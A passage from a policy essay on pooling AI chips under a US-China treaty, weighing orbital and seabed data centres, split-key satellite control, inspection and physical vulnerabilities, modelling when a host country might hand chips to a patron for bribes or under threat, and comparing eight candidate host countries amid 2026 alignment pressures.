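An operator's control over its satellite network has already affected a war. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Outsiders can also attack a network through its ground systems. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, its hackers broke into the management network of Viasat, another satellite operator, and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems without tampering with the satellite.

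China would have no reason to trust this arrangement. According to Slashdot, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has said that Starmind and its competitors will "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". Registering the satellites in a neutral country would change little if American engineers still controlled them.

The best reply is to split the keys, so that the satellites accept a command only if the United States, China and the treaty's inspectorate have all signed it. Controls that are only moderately strong on Earth might be very strong in orbit, because nobody there can try to remove them with tools and time, as a thief who holds the chips on the ground can. This is probably the best argument for putting a pool in space.

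The security of an orbital data centre depends on what happens before launch, because whoever builds the satellites could hide a backdoor in them. Inspectors from both countries would have to watch the assembly of every satellite, check its software and approve each later update. Either country could also stop the whole pool by withholding its approval. That might be acceptable under a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training, but paying customers would not like it.

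Underwater machines offer less protection. Engineers raised the Natick cylinder in about a day, and a coastal state could do the same with a suitable barge. Deep water does not rule out recovery either. In 1974 the CIA lifted part of a sunken Soviet submarine from almost 5,000 metres, using a ship that was supposedly there for deep-sea mining. But the coastal state would usually not need to raise the machines, because it could take over the shore station and run the chips through the existing cable if it could get or bypass the passwords.

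### What inspectors could see

Counting satellites is easier than counting chips on the ground. Radar and telescopes in several countries track everything the size of these satellites in low orbit, and SpaceX publishes the positions of its satellites about once an hour. Observers might also use infrared telescopes to estimate how much heat a satellite gives off, and so roughly how heavily its chips are being used.

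None of this reveals what the chips are doing. One AI1 with the same computing power as a GB300 rack would equal about 180 H100s, far above the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. It could reach their limit for a training run in about two months. Their draft suggests keeping sites within 12 hours of an international airport, which is impossible for a satellite. The Outer Space Treaty does not help much, because Article XII lets countries visit each other's stations on the Moon but does not cover satellites in Earth orbit.

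Proponents could answer that inspectors should build their own sealed monitor into each satellite, with a separate radio. This might work well because, as with the split keys, nobody could tamper with the monitor after launch. But if a monitor failed, nobody could replace it, and the inspectorate would have to choose between switching off a working satellite and leaving it unmonitored.

Divers can check that a hull at 35 metres is still there, but to look inside, inspectors would have to raise it and let out the nitrogen. The seabed may also suit cheating better than compliance, because satellite photographs that reveal a new data centre on land would miss a cluster of hulls under water.

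### Attacks on satellites, cables and hulls

The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests. China's 2007 test, at an altitude of about 865 kilometres, produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. That altitude is within the range the FCC has approved for Starmind.

Proponents can argue that the number of satellites protects the pool, since an attacker would need thousands of missiles to hit 8,300 of them, and that the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites. Both arguments are reasonable against a country like China, which has many satellites to lose. They are weaker against a state with few, and a nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once. An American nuclear test in 1962 damaged several of the few satellites then in orbit. Jamming or hacking the ground stations would be cheaper and would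 leave no debris.

Drones like those that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf can't reach a data centre on the seabed, but they can reach the shore station that powers it. Cables and pipes are easy targets too. Saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic in 2022, at depths of around 70 to 80 metres, and the governments involved spent years arguing over who was responsible. Sound can also do damage. In 2024 researchers led by the University of Florida disrupted hard drives in a submerged metal container by playing sound from about six metres away. Drives without moving parts should be much less vulnerable.

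Under a treaty that relied on denial, being easy to attack could be an advantage. Satellites would serve the same purpose as Plan A's data centres in Mongolia without needing Mongolia's consent, because they pass within range of every power with suitable missiles and have no crews to kill. But missiles that destroyed one country's satellites would scatter debris among the other's, so neither country could be sure of keeping its own chips.

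## When a host would hand over the chips: a worked example

It will be years before orbit or the seabed can hold a large pool of chips, so the first chips pooled under a treaty would probably sit on some government's land. A patron could try to get them by paying that government, threatening it, or both. In the example below, a small host would hand over a million H100-equivalents for about $46 billion. That is more than the chips would cost on the open market, but a great power could afford it. It might also get them for far less by paying the host's leader.

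### The model

The model is illustrative, and most of its inputs are guesses in round numbers. A host that refuses the patron keeps its hosting income but risks retaliation. A host that agrees loses the income, risks punishment by the other parties to the treaty, and gets paid only if the handover succeeds. It therefore hands over the chips when

(1 − q)·O + t·T > R/d + s·S

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
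|---|---|---|
| O | Patron's payment, due only on success | To be calculated |
| q | Chance that someone stops the handover | 0.5 |
| T | Harm the patron threatens if the host refuses | $10 billion |
| t | Chance that the patron carries out the threat | 0.5 |
| R | Yearly hosting income | $1 billion |
| d | Discount rate, at which the host marks down future income | 0.05 |
| S | Punishment by the other parties | $10 billion |
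| s | Chance that they carry it out | 0.8 |

R/d, the present value of an income that never ends, is $20 billion here. The expected punishment adds $8 billion, so agreeing costs the host $28 billion. Refusing costs it an expected $5 billion. The expected payment has to cover the $23 billion difference, and because the host has only an even chance of collecting, the offer has to exceed $46 billion.

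| Change to the example | Tipping offer |
|---|---|
| None | $46 billion |
| Rent of $200 million a year, about what Djibouti gets for four foreign bases | $14 billion |
| Rent of $2 billion a year | $86 billion |
| Host expects the treaty to last only ten more years | $21 billion |
| No threat from the patron | $56 billion |
| Threat of $56 billion instead of $10 billion | Nothing |
| 0.9 chance of stopping the handover | $230 billion |
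| 0.9 chance, and rent of $2 billion a year | $430 billion |

Inspectors who can stop a handover protect the chips better than a generous rent does. Doubling the rent would cost the treaty's members another $1 billion a year and add $40 billion to the tipping offer. Raising q, the chance that a handover is stopped, from 0.5 to 0.9 would add $184 billion, because the host would then collect only one time in ten. Each measure also makes the other more effective.

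This depends on the patron paying afterwards. If it paid in advance, $23 billion would be enough whatever q is. But the host could then keep both the money and the chips, much as Kyrgyzstan did with Russia's money and the Manas base.

### Market prices and national incomes

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, so a million would cost $26 billion. Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar, so the same computing power would cost about $11 billion, excluding servers and buildings. The tipping offer is about twice the first sum and four times the second, so a patron that could buy chips would do that instead of paying the host.

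Prices rise quickly when chips are hard to buy. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs around $400,000 in the United States but $1.1 million on China's black market, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In April 2026 the Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen attributed a near-doubling of the Chinese price to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. At the same markup over the US price, $11 billion of new chips would cost about $31 billion, and that markup comes from a market where smugglers still operate.

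For a small country, $46 billion is an enormous sum, so the next table compares it with each country's approximate annual output. The table also replaces the assumed $10 billion punishment with an estimate for each country. *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (2022), which reviews earlier research, cites an average cost to the target of 4.2% of GDP for comprehensive sanctions. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues found in *Economic Sanctions* (2024) that sanctions imposed in the 2010s and since lifted had lasted 2.7 years on average. The table multiplies these two figures to estimate the punishment and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

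| Country | Annual output | $46 billion equals | Cost of sanctions | Tipping offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | $4 billion | 11 years' output | $0.5 billion | $31 billion |
| Mongolia | $25 billion | 22 months' | $2.8 billion | $35 billion |
| Iceland | $35 billion | 16 months' | $4 billion | $36 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | $550 billion | 1 month's | $62 billion | $130 billion |
| Switzerland | $1,000 billion | 17 days' | $113 billion | $211 billion |

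In the three small economies, ordinary sanctions fall well short of the $10 billion in the example, so almost all the restraint on these hosts comes from the rent. The rich hosts have more to lose, but that also makes them easier to threaten. If the patron threatened the same sanctions for refusing, with the same 0.5 chance of carrying them out, the Swiss tipping offer would fall to $108 billion, while Mongolia's would be $42 billion.

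The sanctions estimate could be wrong in either direction. The average of 2.7 years leaves out sanctions still in force, so it is probably too low. However, Felbermayr and colleagues report that complete trade bans have become extremely rare. United Nations sanctions do more damage, with a cumulative loss of 26% over ten years according to one estimate that *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* cites. But the United States and China can each veto them, and one of the two would probably be the patron.

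### Why the market price is no ceiling

A buyer never needs to pay more than the market price while chips are for sale, as they are today. Colossus 2 alone had grown to 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a patron could match the pool by building one more large data centre. Under a strict treaty, no one would sell chips, and the most a patron would pay is what it expects to gain from having the pool's chips when its rival does not.

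Nobody knows how large that gain is, but it could easily exceed every figure in the first table of offers. A government that saw even a 1% chance that the chips would bring a lead worth a full year of American economic output might value the gain at 1% of that output, or about $300 billion. Raising the money is also feasible, since Epoch AI describes the world's capital spending on AI as already approaching $1 trillion a year. At that rate, $46 billion is about two and a half weeks of spending.

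The patron also risks being caught. Suppose the attempt would cost it an expected $10 billion in retaliation, whether or not it succeeded. With q at 0.5, the chips would have to be worth at least $66 billion to the patron, which is the $46 billion offer plus $20 billion to make up for the retaliation. With q at 0.9, they would have to be worth $330 billion, so a patron that valued them at $300 billion would go ahead only at the lower q. Raising the threshold to $330 billion through rent alone, with q still at 0.5, would take about $7.6 billion a year.

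The gap between the market price and the strategic gain would also widen over time. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so the price of a fixed amount of computing power falls by about a third annually. Under a treaty that stopped new production, the old chips would remain the best available.

### Paying the leader instead

The $20 billion that hosting is worth belongs to the state, so it discourages a handover only if the people who decide expect to benefit from it. A president with a 20% chance of losing office each year might discount future rent at 25% instead of 5%, and the offer needed to get the chips would then drop from $46 billion to $14 billion.

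That president still counts all the country's gains and losses as personal ones. A more selfish leader might get $20 million a year from the site, an income worth $80 million at the same 25% rate. Suppose this leader also faces an 80% chance of losing $100 million to frozen accounts and exile after a handover, and a 50% chance of $100 million in harm after a refusal. The tipping offer is then $220 million, less than 0.5% of the state's price.

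However, a leader who wants to hand over a data centre needs soldiers, ministers and officials to cooperate, or at least not interfere. Selectorate theory explains political behaviour by the size of the winning coalition, the group of supporters a leader needs to stay in office. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) models deals in which one government gives aid in return for a policy concession. In the model, both leaders gain, while the citizens of the receiving country lose. Leaders with small coalitions make such deals more easily because they can compensate their supporters privately. A bribe of $1 billion would give $1 million each to 1,000 key supporters, but only about $330 each to three million voters.

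In an earlier model, presented in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders who depend on large coalitions are among the most likely to buy concessions with aid. A democratic patron is therefore no safer than an autocratic one, at least in this respect.

There is decent evidence that governments pay for temporary influence. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries, which each serve two-year terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rises by 59% when it joins the council, and by more in years with important diplomatic events. A chip host might likewise get its best offers during a crisis, when refusing them matters most for the treaty.

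A patron can offer troops as well as money, and sending a battalion of guards would cost it far less than $46 billion. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a ruling faction may prefer a war that makes the country poorer if it improves the faction's chances of staying in power. The same logic applies to a handover. Suppose a faction controls 80% of the state's resources in office and 20% out of it. If a patron's troops could raise its chance of keeping power from 50% to 80%, the faction would come out ahead even if the deal cost the country a quarter of its resources.

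The bribe might not keep the leader in power. Licht (2009), in *Coming into Money*, found that donors are more likely to send aid to leaders in danger of losing power, but that outside money destabilises autocrats who lack a firm coalition. A bribed president could be overthrown before the lorries arrived, and the next government might cancel the deal. That possibility gives the chips some protection against a slow handover, but hardly any against remote access, which could give the patron what it wanted within days.

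### Bribes and threats together

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models pressure groups that can both bribe and threaten an official. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges. In the model, an official gives in when the bribe is at least the cost of corruption minus the threatened punishment, so each dollar of threatened punishment saves the group a dollar in bribes. The saving is larger in the host's case because the patron pays only on success. With q at 0.5, each dollar of expected harm cuts the necessary offer by two dollars.

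Threats against individuals can work with very little violence. Dal Bó and colleagues describe how the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 mayors had resigned and two were dead.

Paying officials more may not solve this. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but also suffered more criminal violence. By analogy, a higher rent might lead a patron to make threats instead of offers. Requiring several institutions to approve any change at the site would probably help more, because the patron would then have to buy off or threaten all of them.

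### Bluffs

States that threaten other states succeed less often than the imbalance of power would suggest. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41%.

| Circumstances of the threat | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 36% |
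| Threatener spent less | 60% |
| Threatener mobilised troops or held manoeuvres | 50% |
| No such demonstration | 12.5% |
| Nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 18% |

These rates are not estimates of t, the chance that a patron carries out its threat, because a target may give in to a bluff or defy a threat it believes. The sample is also selective, because Sechser left out threats without an explicit demand. It would miss any small country that did what a neighbouring great power wanted before being asked.

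In another article, *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that strong states have a poor record because weak states fear that giving in once will invite more demands, and strong threateners tend to underestimate this fear. Threateners can compensate by demanding less or offering side payments. A patron that combined a threat with a payment and asked for computing time instead of the whole site would be doing both.

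Geography also matters. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work better when the threatener could seize the disputed thing and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Both conditions would hold if China threatened Mongolia over a data centre there, but much less so if it threatened Switzerland over one.

In the example, a bluff makes only a modest difference. If the host were sure that the patron would do nothing, the tipping offer would rise from $46 billion to $56 billion. The host's judgement would matter much more if the patron threatened $56 billion of harm. The host would then hand over the chips for nothing if it thought the patron as likely as not to act, but would still demand $56 billion if it saw no danger.

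### How much the punishment deters

The other parties can bluff too, and the host may doubt that they would punish it or that the punishment would last. Felbermayr and colleagues analysed 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Of those meant to defend human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 15% failed, 5% ended in a settlement and the rest were still in force. Among sanctions with aims unrelated to security, those meant to change a specific policy had the highest failure rate. These outcomes are based on public statements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, which have a reason to claim success.

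Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than those meant to end one. Sanctions under a chip treaty would also have to work as a deterrent, because once the patron has trained a model, the host cannot undo it, however severe the sanctions. The success rates may understate how well sanctions deter, because when the threat alone works, no sanctions are imposed and the case is not counted.

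The punishment would have to be fast, automatic and shared by many countries to be credible. Felbermayr and colleagues report that multilateral sanctions have significantly stronger economic effects than unilateral ones. A host with large reserves abroad could lose access to them within days, as Russia did at Euroclear, and the chip supplier could stop sending parts. The patron would presumably offer to cover the host's losses, which would cost the patron very little if the host were the size of Djibouti.

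### Who would keep the bargain?

A host also has to consider whether the patron would pay. Powell studied bargaining in which neither side can commit to keeping its promises. In such bargaining, a state that grows stronger through a concession has a reason to renege on what it still owes. Chips are an extreme case, because a patron that used them to gain a decisive lead would have little to fear from an unpaid host. If the host thought the patron had only an even chance of paying after a successful handover, the tipping offer would double to $92 billion.

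Threats have the same problem. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often refuse because they expect punishment even if they comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, also argue that coercion needs a believable promise of restraint as well as a believable threat. A host that handed over the chips would have given up its best leverage, and the patron could come back with new demands.

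Paying for computing time by the hour would get around much of this distrust. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military power. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and never fights. Similarly, a treaty that would punish the removal of 800 lorries of chips could fail to stop a patron from using a few more chips every week.

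A sudden handover is more likely to start a war. In Powell's model, a rival that cares enough about the future will attack first if waiting would cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, assuming war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Nobody knows whether a million chips would shift the odds that much. A government that believed superintelligence was close might well think so, which would give it a reason to strike the site as soon as it suspected a deal.

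### When hosting is a burden

The model assumes that the host wants to keep the site. The host may instead fear that the chips will make it a target, since data centres in the Gulf became targets in 2026. If hosting brings a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost the country $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. That cancels the rent and lowers the tipping offer to $6 billion. At 3%, the host would give the chips to any patron willing to take them away.

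Extra rent would help only if it rose with the host's fear, which could increase sharply in a crisis. It might be cheaper to give a frightened host a lawful way to stop hosting working chips, such as the right to have inspectors disable them at short notice. Without such an option, a deal with the patron may be the host's quickest way to get rid of the chips.

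## Candidate countries compared

No real country closely matches the imaginary host in the worked example. Of eight plausible candidates, Switzerland probably comes closest, because it has enough electricity and a real army, though all its neighbours are in or close to the Western camp. Uruguay is more independent of both great powers but would have to give the site most of its electricity. The Gulf states have more experience with foreign chips than any of the eight, but Iran has already shown that it can hit data centres there.

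### The eight countries side by side

The table assumes a pool of a million H100-equivalents that draws 1.4 gigawatts, or about 12 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. National figures are approximate and mostly from 2023 and 2024. Distances are between capitals, and the trade column counts the EU as one partner. The last column gives approximate 2023 scores on the World Bank's political stability index, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. Differences in score of 0.2 or 0.3 mean little.

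| Country | Electricity generated per year | Share a 1.4 GW site would take | Alliance or neutrality | Armed forces | Distance to Washington / Beijing | Main trading partner | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 75 TWh | 16% | Permanently neutral | 140,000, mostly militia | 6,600 / 8,100 km | EU | 1.1 |
| Iceland | 20 TWh | 60% | NATO | None | 4,500 / 7,900 km | EU | 1.3 |
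| Norway | 155 TWh | 8% | NATO | 25,000, plus Home Guard | 6,200 / 7,000 km | EU | 0.9 |
| Singapore | 58 TWh | 21% | No formal alliance; hosts US ships | 51,000, plus 250,000 reservists | 15,500 / 4,500 km | China | 1.4 |
| Kazakhstan | 115 TWh | 10% | Russian-led alliance | 39,000 | 9,500 / 3,700 km | EU, then China | −0.2 |
| Mongolia | 9 TWh | Over 130% | No alliance | 10,000 | 10,400 / 1,200 km | China | 0.7 |
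| Uruguay | 15 TWh | 80% | Inter-American defence treaty | 21,000 | 8,500 / 19,200 km | China | 1.0 |
| New Zealand | 44 TWh | 27% | Allied with Australia | 9,000 | 14,100 / 10,800 km | China | 1.4 |

The share of national electricity output that the site would use is only a first test, because homes and factories already use most of the electricity. Norway could still supply the site easily, since it exported about 18 TWh a year more than it imported in 2023 and 2024.

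### Short of electricity: Iceland, Uruguay and Mongolia

Iceland's power supply is small but very secure. Its hydroelectric and geothermal plants need no imported fuel, and no cable connects its grid to another country, so nobody could cut off the electricity without attacking Iceland. The site would need about as much power as the country's three aluminium smelters use together. The treaty's members could buy out the smelters' contracts, which would be expensive but much faster than building new dams. The strongest point against Iceland is that it has no army, which made it easy for Britain to occupy in 1940. It relies on NATO and a defence agreement with the United States, so China would see it as an American site.

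Uruguay is a stable democracy far from both great powers, and neither has an obvious military reason to be there. It has also resisted pressure from a larger neighbour over a foreign-owned plant. Argentine protesters blocked a border bridge for more than three years, until 2010, to stop a Finnish company's pulp mill, and Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice. The mill opened anyway, and the court let it keep running, though it found that Uruguay had failed to consult Argentina properly. The main obstacle is electricity. A million-chip site would need about 3.4 gigawatts of new wind turbines, more than twice Uruguay's current wind capacity, plus backup for calm days. Uruguay also shares its largest dam with Argentina. Its armed forces could do little to stop a determined landing.

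Mongolia generates less electricity in a year than the site would use, and imports some of its power from Russia and China. It is a democracy that has built ties with distant "third neighbours" such as the United States and Japan, which is the best argument for it as a neutral host. But it sends about 90% of its exports to China. When the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, China suspended loan talks and imposed new fees on goods crossing the border. A month later, Mongolia's foreign minister said the government would not let the Dalai Lama visit again during its term. A host that gave in so quickly over a religious visit would be unlikely to protect American chips from China, which rules Mongolia out for anything but Plan A.

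### A patron next door: Norway and Kazakhstan

Norway has the best power supply of the eight, a capable army, and a state investment fund that makes the country very hard to bribe. Its weakness is that it is a founding member of NATO and lets American forces use several of its bases. China has some influence over Norway's diplomatic language. It froze political relations in 2010, after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, and Norway ended the freeze in 2016 by promising not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests". In a serious crisis, Norway would still side with the United States, which it needs for protection against Russia.

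Kazakhstan already hosts something close to a pooled strategic asset. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept up to 90 tonnes of its own low-enriched uranium at a Kazakh plant, as a reserve for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. Kazakhstan has honoured the arrangement, but this is weak evidence that it would leave pooled chips alone, because it mines more uranium than any other country and has little reason to seize the reserve.

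Kazakhstan's record with computers is worse. Bitcoin miners moved there after China banned their industry in 2021, and they soon used about a gigawatt. In January 2022, during violent protests, the government shut down the internet, which took the miners offline. Later that month the grid operator cut off their electricity because the country was short of power. During the protests, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also asked Russia and its allies for troops, and about 2,500 arrived within days. They left within two weeks, but Russia would hardly need to invade if it can send soldiers at the president's request. Kazakhstan also sends about 80% of its oil exports through Russia, so it would struggle to refuse Russian demands even with no troops in the country.

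### More balanced cases: Switzerland, Singapore and New Zealand

In Switzerland, the site would use more electricity than the country's largest nuclear plant produces. That is manageable over a year, but Switzerland usually imports power in winter, when its rivers and reservoirs are low. The neighbours that supply this power would also press it to join sanctions in a war. Switzerland would lose a lot by stealing the chips, which is still the strongest point in its favour. Its secret cooperation with American intelligence over Crypto AG is the strongest point against it.

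Singapore has the strongest armed forces for its size and close relations with both rivals. American warships use its naval base, and China is its largest trading partner. China has also shown how it can apply pressure. In November 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and kept them for two months. A ship carrying replacement chips would be just as easy to stop. Singapore also has little spare land or electricity. Its data centres already use about 1.4 gigawatts, and the pool would double that. About 95% of its electricity comes from imported natural gas.

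New Zealand has refused its main protector, the United States, before. In 1985 it turned away an American warship because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Washington suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand the next year, but New Zealand has kept its ban on nuclear ships.

New Zealand was less firm with France. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, killing a photographer, and a court sentenced two of them to ten years in prison. France restricted some imports from New Zealand and could have helped to shut its butter out of Europe. In 1986 New Zealand gave in to this economic pressure and handed over the prisoners in exchange for an apology, $7 million and a promise not to obstruct its butter exports. France then broke the agreement by bringing both agents home before they had spent the required three years on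 a Pacific island. China would also object that New Zealand shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance.

### Where each country fails

The next table applies three tests. A country passes on power if it could supply the site's electricity without cutting off many existing customers. It passes on independence if no great power, or bloc close to one, has a strong hold over it. It passes on defence if its own forces could delay an attacker for a few days, which should give staff enough time to disable the chips. These are rough judgements, and several could reasonably go the other way.

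| Country | Power | Independence from one patron | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Passes, but tight in winter | Doubtful | Passes |
| Iceland | Fails, unless smelters close | Fails: United States | Fails |
| Norway | Passes | Fails: United States | Passes |
| Singapore | Doubtful | Doubtful | Passes |
| Kazakhstan | Doubtful | Fails: Russia | Fails against its neighbours |
| Mongolia | Fails | Fails: China | Fails |
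| Uruguay | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| New Zealand | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful: distance helps more than its army |

A shortage of power is the easiest of these failures to fix, because the treaty could make the site smaller. A site with a tenth of the pool, or 100,000 H100s, would need about 8% of Uruguay's electricity. A thief who seized those chips would still need only two months to repeat the largest known training run, but that is ten times as long as with the full million. The other failures are much harder to fix, such as Iceland's lack of an army, which it could not raise quickly, and Mongolia's border with China.

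Rich countries are also harder to bribe. Under the worked example's assumptions and the same sanctions estimate, a patron would have to offer Uruguay about $45 billion, New Zealand $77 billion, Norway $120 billion and Singapore $130 billion.

### What commercial rankings leave out

Cheap electricity matters little to where companies build. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in computing among 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of producing computing power, and everyone pays similar prices for it, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. The model treats slow connections between seller and buyer as a trade cost and adds a "sovereignty premium" for each pair of countries that distrust each other. In the model, distrust by rich buyers eliminates nearly all of the poorer countries' potential exports.

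Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres. Its reversal over the Manas air base would give a treaty's members doubts about relying on it, and commercial buyers seem to share those doubts. Borrowing costs also matter more than electricity costs. Lokshin estimates that paying ten percentage points more for capital adds about $0.29 to each hour of a chip's use, four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. For a million chips running all year, the extra borrowing cost is about $2.5 billion, compared with $600 million for the difference in electricity costs. This gap would be smaller for a treaty pool made up of chips that countries already own, because it would need less borrowing.

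Lokshin's main conclusion is that credibility outweighs cheap power. In the model, credibility includes stable regulation, reliable power contracts and political alignment with the buyer. The first two would help any chip host, but alignment would not, because the two main chip owners are rivals. Norway, for example, might face almost no premium from American buyers and a large one from Chinese buyers. A company would sell to the Americans, but a treaty needs a host that is acceptable even to the side that rates it lower.

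The Carnegie Endowment's ranking, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, covers ten countries but none of the eight candidates. In it, how quickly a site can get power matters most. A one-year delay in getting power costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. With that delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Germany ranks last. A hot climate costs only about $60 million more than Finland's cool one, so Singapore's heat should be a minor disadvantage.

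Delay also matters for a treaty because the chips stay within reach of their owners' governments until the site opens. A two-year delay would use up about half the chips' useful life for frontier training. Countries short of electricity could not easily open a site sooner by installing their own gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that one of the largest turbine manufacturers is sold out through 2028, and that this approach suits sites of a few hundred megawatts better than gigawatt sites.

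Neither analysis includes the cost of seizure by the host country. That is reasonable for a company, which can insure a data centre or build another. But a single seizure could defeat the purpose of a treaty, so even a small chance of one matters more than any difference in building costs.

Some of what lets a country build data centres quickly may also make it a dangerous host. The UAE leads the Carnegie ranking partly because officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. The same officials could order the utilities to keep supplying a stolen site, or to cut off an operator that refused to cooperate. In a slower country, the courts, regulators and local governments that can delay a data centre might also delay a government that wanted to hand it over.

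### Pressure to choose a side

Several candidates have become less neutral since December 2025, when the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. China's rival body is the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, counted 38 members a month later.

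*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft US State Department letter, leaked in August 2026, which told 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. The draft warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment. Countries that joined the Chinese organisation would lose their place in the American one and their access to shared investment opportunities.

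*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that Norway, Singapore and Kazakhstan had all joined Pax Silica by late June. The other five candidates have not signed. The three members seem to understand the commitment differently.

In the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, a minister presented membership partly as a security measure, saying that international cooperation also enhances Norway's security. This is consistent with Norway's NATO membership and makes the country even less likely to be acceptable to China.

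Singapore has tried to keep its options open. Its digital ministry stressed in December 2025 that the declaration was non-binding (MDDI (2025)), which is hard to reconcile with the American draft. In September 2026 Singapore was also considering an invitation to join the Chinese organisation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). The Asia Society describes Southeast Asian governments as hedging, and thinks they see Pax Silica membership as a bet on visible alignment with Washington.

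Kazakhstan was also a founding member of the Chinese organisation (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). In September it was still the only country in both groups, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Dual membership is roughly what one would want in a host that both rivals must trust, but the American draft treats it as a problem to eliminate.

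The pressure may also extend to which law applies on a host's territory. In May 2026 a Philippine official said the United States had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. The Philippines refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. A chip host could face a similar request, and granting it to one owner would leave the other with little reason to trust the site.

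A treaty between Washington and Beijing could exempt the host country from all this, but it may be years away, and countries are choosing sides now. By then a candidate might have built its data centres with American money or trained its officials to run Chinese systems, and an exemption would not undo that.

### A tax on building abroad

President Trump has since gone further and objected to any American data centres in other countries. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, he said the United States would put "a tremendous tax" on companies that build them. He said he had not yet told his own officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or date, and no White House release that day set out a policy (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

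Trump's stated reason was that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Daly and Cooper 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He may have meant that China would win the business or that it would get control of the data centres. The second would be a fear of seizure, which a chip treaty would also have to overcome. That fear would be stronger if some of the chips at the site were Chinese.

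Trump's one example was a project in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow. He did not name the company, but Stan notes that Google had announced €13 billion of investment in four Finnish sites in September. Finland belongs to both NATO and Pax Silica, and it does well in Carnegie's ranking. If Trump objects to American chips there, he would probably object more to putting them in Uruguay or Switzerland, in the same building as China's.

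The remarks may never become policy, and a tax on companies would not stop the government itself from sending chips abroad under a treaty. Trump also said that day that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, so he has not ruled out a deal. But he wants the jobs and data centres in the United States, and in the same week the Senate passed a bill to speed up construction of the power plants and transmission lines the data centres need. An American negotiator would therefore have to persuade Washington to accept a third-state host before proposing one to Beijing.
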